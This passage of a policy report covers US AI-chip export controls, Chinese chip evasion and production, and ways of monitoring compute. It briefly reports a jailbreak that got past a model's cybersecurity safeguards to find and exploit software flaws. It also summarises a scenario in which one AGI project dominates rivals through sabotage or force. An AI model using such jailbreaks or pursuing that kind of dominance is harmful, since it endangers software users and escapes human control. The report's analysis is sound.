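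The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. CSIS counts 35,000 GB300s as equal to about 132,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole tier 2 country. But a company with the special status could have had about 270,000 by the end of 2026, and CSIS thought the UAE was well placed to get that status for its companies, so the new terms were not clearly more generous to G42. The larger difference was in what the United States required in return. The Diffusion Rule had required security and separation from China, and the Gulf agreements added investment in the United States.

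The American arrangement with the UAE comes closest to a settlement, and the United States has since written part of it into its regulations. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that Commerce changed its country groups in the UAE's favour in July 2026 and kept that treatment in the rule it issued in November. Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE still need a licence, but officials start from a presumption of approval. The seller needs no licence if everyone who will receive and use the chips is on a published list of approved entities.

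A place on that list is worth more than a single licence, though Commerce can amend the list at any time. The UAE also had unusual bargaining power because it could offer money and cheap energy. Few countries in tier 2 could promise to match every data centre at home with one in the United States.

### A percentage of sales to China

The United States has kept its best AI chips from China since October 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there, but in April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 too. The government relented in July, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

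In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the law on export controls forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government got round both bans in January 2026 by putting a 25 per cent import tariff on certain advanced chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the government can tax a chip bound for China when it enters the United States on the way.

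The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A seller's exports to China must not take factory capacity away from chips for the United States, and it can ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships for use in the United States. If Nvidia ships a million H200s to American users, it can send up to 500,000 to China. Only chips of the same model count, so selling newer ones at home doesn't raise the limit. The Chinese buyer must also screen its remote users to keep out companies that American rules bar from using the chips.

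The US government's 25 per cent share does not itself improve security, because it does not make an H200 any less useful to a Chinese laboratory. The security terms are the limit on volume, the priority for American customers and the screening. The arrangement therefore raises revenue while partly restricting China's access to chips. Supporters argue that the sales themselves improve security by keeping Chinese developers reliant on American technology and taking business away from Huawei. Opponents answer that computing power is what Chinese laboratories lack most. The supporters' argument rests on Hirschman's influence effect and the opponents' on his supply effect, and the United States has tried to pursue some of each.

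On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Chinese officials also discouraged the country's companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. Even if all of them were to China, a 15 per cent share for the United States would have been $7.5 million. In February 2026 Nvidia said the United States had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let them in.

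Many Chinese companies would probably have paid the surcharge, because the chips were better than any they could buy at home. But their government also had to consider that every H200 they bought would be a sale lost to Huawei and would leave China more exposed the next time the United States changed its policy. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this kind of anti-coercion policy.

### The order to Anthropic

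A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for something others can still export freely. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

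Anthropic believed that officials had acted after learning of a *jailbreak*, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks, and the jailbreak could apparently bypass some of those restrictions. The company called the order disproportionate and said the same standard, if applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

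The government had a security case. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, cite reports that another American company had warned senior officials about the jailbreak. It reportedly let users make the model find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. A hostile intelligence service could do a lot of damage with that in a few days, which is a reason to stop access before investigating. The lawyers accept that public reports about the models' abilities give the government's concern a factual basis.

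They are much more doubtful about the order's legal basis. Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, and Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

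Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now provide that model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

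While the order lasted, it denied access to nearly all foreign customers. They could not offer better security or a promise of good conduct in exchange for access, because nobody had set terms for them. Anthropic could negotiate, and the commitments it published afterwards look more like a settlement.

The order may also have influenced other developers. On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, another company said it had shown the government its new models before launch and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. The company may have agreed in any case, since an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation of this kind. But seeing a competitor's newest products shut down overnight would have given it more reason to volunteer.

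### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent one in another country. The Trump administration moved to restrict this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

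The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing the limit of 12 million by 15,824 gives about 758 chips. TechCrunch put it at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is tiny by the standards of leading developers such as OpenAI. If a network joins chips in several buildings into one system, the limit applies to all of them together.

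Anyone who sells chips to a foreign data centre must now find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't say, the law presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use. The rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

The conditions still apply after the chips are sold. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. Those 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million units, so the Norwegian company would need an American licence even though the chips hadn't moved. Sellers have to warn buyers of this when they ship chips without a licence, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*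 (2026).

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies, if the supplier files a report.

Commerce also began to require a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight counts the UAE as a sixth new destination, but the UAE gets the easier terms described above. Companies with American headquarters don't need a licence for the other five countries, though they have to report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia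 can therefore import chips without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The government can supervise American companies more easily, but the exemption also helps them win business.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned governments that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the American export-control system. Malaysia seems to have anticipated the warning. Its trade minister had said the week before that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

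The security argument for the new rule is that if the United States won't sell a company 10,000 chips because it might use them to develop weapons or plan cyberattacks, it makes little sense to let it rent 10,000 chips in another country. Commerce calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones. The legal argument is weaker, because the rule departs from Commerce's earlier advice on remote access, as the Anthropic order also did. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that Commerce had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

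According to WilmerHale, the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pointedly says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The rule denies compute to Chinese companies, although officials will consider licences case by case. Other companies' data centres can keep buying American chips if they know their customers and keep Chinese use small. The rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights. But the United States kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it gave up little of its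 power to set new terms later.

### The price of changing the terms

A Malaysian company that planned a large data centre in 2024 needed no American licence for its chips. The United States announced a cap for the whole country in January 2025, dropped it in May, and announced in November 2026 that the company would need a licence. The November rule also prevents Israeli chip designers from qualifying as "authorized" designers because of where their headquarters are, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that Commerce hasn't already approved individually.

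Commerce also announced in November that an older control had always covered some rented chips. It said sellers had needed a licence if a Chinese company was buying the chips through someone else or renting more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. If they are correct, some companies broke the control without realising it. Commerce advised companies that had read the control differently to report themselves.

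Changes like these weaken the American offer because they make it harder to believe that the United States will keep to its limits. A government that reads the Anthropic letter has to plan for losing a model overnight, and one that has just negotiated over chips has to wonder whether the next administration will honour the terms. CSIS warned in 2025 that a slow drift away from American technology was a greater danger to the United States than open defiance.

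The government can answer that the technology changes too quickly for stable rules. When Nvidia designed new chips to fit just under the 2022 limits, officials could not have tightened those limits if they had promised to leave the rules unchanged for five years. Uncertainty can also strengthen a control, because companies that aren't sure where the line is stay well away from it. Rhodium Group found that a January 2025 rule on chip factories immediately made foreign manufacturers less willing to work with Chinese designers.

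That answer is persuasive when the aim is to deny access. China already expects the worst from American export controls and is building its own chips, so an unpredictable rule does little further damage to its trust in the United States. The answer is much less persuasive for Malaysia, Israel or Anthropic's customers, whom the United States wants to keep. CNAS's index shows that many governments still build their AI projects with American companies, but they have few alternatives, so this is weak evidence that they would stay if a good one appeared.

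## Can control of compute be evaded or replicated?

China has more reason than any other country to look for a substitute for American AI chips. By late 2026 its companies were using smuggled chips, renting chips in other countries, buying Chinese ones, and finding ways to train good models with less computing power. The smuggled and rented chips are mostly American designs, so using them gets round the controls without ending China's dependence. Only Chinese production could end that dependence, but Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

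### How much China rents and smuggles

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated in October 2026 that China had access to computing power equal to 4.6 million Nvidia H100s. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the total includes chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use through foreign clouds. Mint reports that chips rented abroad made up 24 per cent of the total and smuggled chips 22 per cent. Those shares equal about 1.1 million and 1 million H100s.

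IFP also expected the rented part to reach 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, almost a third of a projected total of 8.8 million. It made that forecast before the American rule of November 2026, which restricts all but small rentals to Chinese companies.

*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the rented share a little lower, at about a fifth. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, but it has since rebuilt its model, so the drop doesn't mean that Chinese companies now rent less. It estimates that rented chips provide a larger share, a third, of the computing power China can use to train the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says he found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories.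 The United States bars those chips from China, so if he is right, the laboratories rented or smuggled them.

Cloud companies rarely publish who rents their chips, so researchers have to infer these figures, and even China's total is very uncertain. In April one ChinaTalk author counted chips and got about 2.7 million H100s. Another, who hadn't seen that result, got 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training need. The agreement gives only limited support for the total, because the second estimate depends on an uncertain assumption about how many chips are in use. The author found that China needed at least 558,000 H100s running, then assumed that only a fifth of its chips were running at any moment. The author thought the true share could be between 10 and 30 per cent, which would put the total between 5.6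 million and 1.9 million.

The evidence for smuggling is firmer because prosecutors and journalists have documented specific shipments. One American indictment alleges that a company sent China at least $510 million worth of servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up such cases and finds diverted or missing chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate is higher, at 660,000, because much smuggling goes undetected. The one-third share of China's compute mentioned earlier is based on that estimate. IFP's 22 per cent is lower mainly because its total includes chips rented in other countries. Without them, the share rises to 29 per cent.

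Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, takes the difference as a sign of smuggling, although two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. According to Business Today, the investment bank Jefferies thinks as many as 240,000 Nvidia chips may have reached China in all. That figure is closer to Epoch's than it appears, because Jefferies counts individual chips, and many of Nvidia's newer ones have the computing power of several H100s.

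These estimates are not fully independent. Tim Fist of IFP wrote the CNAS paper with Erich Grunewald, who now estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

The United States can take away rented chips more easily than smuggled ones, because the companies that own the rented chips want to keep buying from Nvidia. The day after the November rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre company that reportedly serves Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase. Mint also reports that some operators had written contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if American rules changed. But people in the industry expect some small companies with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China. ChinaTalk's estimate that the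 rule could add about six months to the American lead therefore depends on how well Washington enforces the rule.

### What limits Chinese chip production

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make about 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so its output equals 23 million H100s and Huawei's only 880,000. IFP's estimate for Huawei is lower still, at 1 to 2 per cent of all American production, according to Feith in a Hudson Institute paper.

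Huawei could not make even that many chips without foreign memory. Epoch divides the 1.5 million by the memory they use:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory from the old foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce its own in quantity. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba, compete with Huawei for CXMT's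 memory. Epoch assumes they get about a quarter of it in 2026, so including their output would not change the estimate much.

Processor supply is less of a constraint for now. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. A die is a single piece of silicon, and an Ascend 950 contains two. SMIC also plans to double its capacity for this class of chip in 2026, according to AI Central.

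It is harder to say how many of those dies would work, because SMIC does not publish its *yield*, the share of dies without a fatal defect. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will keep such figures secret so that the United States can't judge its strengths or weaknesses. Each of the two main dies in Huawei's 2025 chip measured about 665 square millimetres, and each in the Ascend 950 measures about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the larger dies would work and 45 per cent of the smaller ones.

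Using smaller dies reduces each chip's computing power. The Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations a second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million for Nvidia's next chips.

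Huawei's lower computing power per gigabyte of memory will matter more as the memory shortage eases. Epoch compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. In 2028, it should have only 11 times as much memory but get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. The overall gap would therefore only halve, to about 100 times.

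Epoch also tried more generous assumptions. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If China increased its capacity for high-bandwidth memory eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. That would be more computing power than China has today from all sources, but at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

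Huawei is closer to Nvidia at running finished models, which often depends more on memory speed, or how quickly data can reach the processor, than on calculation speed. At the prices Epoch assumes, $20,000 for the best Ascend 950 and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and it planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. Nvidia's standard system connects 72, but any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed, which Huawei can't offer in its 8,192-chip systems.

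Training is a harder test of Chinese chips. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese laboratories, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, so it went back to Nvidia. According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027. If V5 performs well, it will show that a Chinese laboratory can train a strong model on Chinese chips, but not that China has enough of them for everyone else.

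### Did the controls speed up China's programme?

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to make chips it would otherwise have bought. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production grew faster while the controls were in force, and that some developers had begun to train and run models on Chinese chips. Companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy elsewhere, and complaints from Huawei's customers help it fix its software. Epoch thinks this could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest.

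China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included semiconductors in its Made in China 2025 plan the next year, well before the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips in 2022, before the broad American controls of that October. The Institute for Progress argues that China will protect the market for its own chips whatever the United States does, through purchasing rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. If so, American sales would add to China's computing power without slowing its own chip industry.

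The H200 episode supports that view. When the United States offered to sell these chips in late 2025, Chinese customs officers received orders to block them, according to AI Central. But the controls had already been in force for three years, and Chinese officials had good reason to expect that Washington might change its policy again. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence of how hard they would have pushed Huawei's chips if nobody had cut off Nvidia's.

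Both sides are probably right about different parts of the supply chain. The controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia, but they also deprived SMIC and CXMT of the machines they needed to serve those customers well. Replication is also harder here than in the earlier cases. The Soviet Union needed uranium for a handful of bombs and Europe needed one reliable rocket, but China needs millions of chips a year, and those chips have to keep improving because Nvidia's chips keep improving.

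### How far efficiency makes up for fewer chips

Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 (Epoch AI).

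The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. That buys it only months because the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability falls very quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the amount falls about 20-fold a year, once someone else has reached that level. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the computing power would then have to wait

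12 × ln(16) / ln(20) ≈ 11 months

before it could train the same model. The uncertainty is very large. MIRI's 80 per cent range runs from 2-fold to 200-fold a year, which would make the wait anything from four years to about six months.

Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that IFP reached a similar answer by another method. IFP found that 16 times the computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but measured a lead of only six and a half months. It attributes most of the difference to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China denies American claims that its companies do this aggressively and maliciously.

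Followers also save money by skipping the leader's failed experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went to the final training of the models it released. A rival that learns what worked can avoid much of the remaining spending. SemiAnalysis finds that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each new generation.

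Chinese developers achieved some of this efficiency themselves. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) reports that a shortage of chips pushed them towards their own innovations, and DeepSeek in particular became known for getting more out of fewer chips.

Computing power still matters. If DePue is right, several of the best Chinese models were trained on Nvidia's newest chips, so their short lag partly reflects evasion of the controls. Someone also has to train the stronger model before anyone can distil it. A laboratory that can train one good model may still lack the chips to serve hundreds of millions of users or to run many experiments at once.

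An average lag can also hide larger gaps in particular skills. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same difference.

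### What other countries can build

Most countries have fewer engineers and less money than China. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a handful can keep pace with the leaders in training models, because the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A government that paid for a frontier model today would have to spend between 8 and 43 times as much to train another in three years. It would also need a large supply of foreign chips, and researchers whom American companies could hire away.

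Running a model is much easier. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. At Epoch's price, those chips cost about $320,000. A government would need many such servers to run the model for a whole civil service, but nobody abroad could switch them off by revoking an account, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

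Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries control where models run, what data they use and who may use them, and keep open-weight models in reserve. They also suggest that neighbouring countries pool their computing power. Countries that can't each afford a large data centre could then share the cost of servers and staff, but they would still have to buy chips from abroad and agree on whose work goes first in an emergency.

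Open models are a useful reserve, but their supply is not guaranteed. Nobody can recall weights a country has already downloaded, but developers can stop publishing new ones. American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds. If they did, a country that relied on Kimi K3 might have to choose between the model and good relations with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guaranteed access to the best closed models as well. They also want governments to keep up basic cyber security, since most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched software.

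For many purposes, a country could manage with a model several months behind the best. This fallback is worst in fields such as cyber defence, where attackers may already be using a better one.

### Could a temporary lead become permanent?

In the earlier cases, a controller's lead shrank as others built their own supply. AI may be different because it can help with AI research. A country with more computing power might improve its AI so quickly that others never close a gap of a few months.

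In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe how one project could become dominant. A company, country or coalition is the first to build AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and keeps control of it. It sets the AGI to work on AI research, and each improvement produces a better researcher, until the AI far surpasses human abilities. The project becomes so much more capable than everyone else that nobody can resist it, and it uses this advantage to stop others from building the same thing, by sabotage, persuasion or force. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative and think it depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders.

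Whether the second step starts depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and their extra work leads to g more doublings. Those lead to another g², and so on. If g is 0.5, the total number of doublings is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2. The feedback speeds up progress but dies away. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress sustains itself even without more chips.

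Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, which puts g below 1. That is evidence against the American lead already becoming permanent, but g could rise as AI takes over more of the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that progress could well sustain itself once AI did all the research.

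A common objection to predictions of runaway AI progress is that researchers need chips to run experiments, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading laboratories. In one version of their model, extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could not. If the second version is right, runaway progress is less likely, though whoever controls the chips has more power over how fast everyone's AI improves.

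A temporary lead could also be decisive. If AI research sped up tenfold, a rival six months behind would be missing what now takes five years to develop, and the leader might do a great deal with that advantage before the rival caught up. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, but an advanced AI might offer ways to stop a rival without a war.

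Rivals might also find it harder to keep up. They catch up quickly now partly because American companies sell access to their best models, which lets others study and distil them. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would give them much less to learn from. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that other governments could threaten to withhold chipmaking components, or even threaten war, to get a share of the technology. Those threats would have to work before the leader stopped needing the components.

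Fear of a permanent lead could do harm even if the theory is wrong. A government that expects to lose its independence once a rival builds AGI has little reason to accept a settlement and wait. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941 when they decided to fight while they still had oil. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries left out of such a project might steal its model weights, take shortcuts on safety to overtake it, or attack its facilities. They suggest giving those countries a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project won't later violate their sovereignty.

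## How can the use of compute be monitored?

Governments can rely on one another's assurances about AI only if they can check them. To do that, a monitor needs to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, who uses them and what for. Some of this can be learned from sales records, without anyone entering a data centre. The most intrusive proposals call for sealing every chip in a box with a second processor that checks everything going in and out.

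### Why monitors start with the chips

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues gave the first full account of how governments could use compute to govern AI. They argued that compute has four useful properties. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can keep chips from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, because anyone who counts the chips can work out how much computing they could do. Its supply is also concentrated, so a monitor can start counting at the few companies that make the chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to track because they are so easy to copy.

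Later work has qualified all four properties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion weights, and nobody knows whether the method will work for the largest models. If it does, it would make training much harder to detect. Smuggling and cloud rental have shown that determined users are hard to exclude, and Chinese production is slowly making supply less concentrated.

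Counting operations also reveals less about a model than it used to. A developer can distil a large model into a small one, or improve a finished model by giving it more computing time for each answer. Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it. Some dangerous but specialised models never needed much computing, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledged.

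Laws based on counts of training operations still depend largely on developers' honesty. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. But according to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists the main ones, roughly from least to most intrusive, with their ratings and who would likely hold the information. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research.

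| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Who would hold the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and customs records | Usable now | Governments |
| Chip registry | Near-term | A government or an international body |
| Customer checks | Near-term | Chip sellers and cloud providers |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | The chipmaker, or whoever runs the check |
| Site inspection | Usable now | The inspectors |
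| Power use | Usable now for rough detection | Data centres and electricity companies |
| Classifying cloud workloads | Usable now if users don't disguise them | Cloud providers |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | The chip's owner or a regulator |
| Hardware that enforces rules | Needs research | Depends on who sets the rules |
| Approval by several states | Speculative | The states that hold the keys |

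### Who bought the chips, and who rents them?

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each change of owner or location until someone scraps the chip. New chips would be fairly easy to register, since fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. But a registry would miss older chips unless their owners declared them, and Chinese-made chips unless China took part.

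A registry can also list a front company instead of the real buyer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC knew how many chips it had sold and to which company, but a registry with the same information would not have shown who was behind the purchase.

Sellers of AI chips can check customers before a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends software that searches company filings for hidden owners and links to restricted firms. Sellers can also check whether a customer's planned use of the chips fits its business. These checks don't reveal what the customer does with the chips after the sale.

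Cloud providers can see more of how compute is used because they bill for each hour, though each provider sees only its own customers. BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. A developer could in theory hide such a run by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations with different providers. The providers would notice only if they compared their records. The American rule of November 2026 now requires many chip sellers to find out who a data centre's customers are, so customer checks have advanced since Ansari rated them.

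### Locating a chip from a distance

Software can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the message and reply together travelled at most 1,200 km, so the chip must be within 600 km. It could be in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, but not in mainland China.

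A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network could have caused the delay. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it has left the country. Grunewald makes the same point in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describing the method as a way to rule out greater distances.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It would need a few dozen servers around the world. Chips in a warehouse or shipping container wouldn't respond to the servers, so smugglers would have some time before anyone could tell a stolen chip from an unused one.

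Smugglers could try to fake a chip's location by copying its secret key into a machine near the server. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports a chip-tracking law, accepts that software alone is easier to fool than protections built into the chip. It argues that software checks would still deter smuggling for large data centres, because smugglers would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

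Chipmakers have disagreed in public about whether they can track their chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the proposed tracking requirements were untested and might be unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

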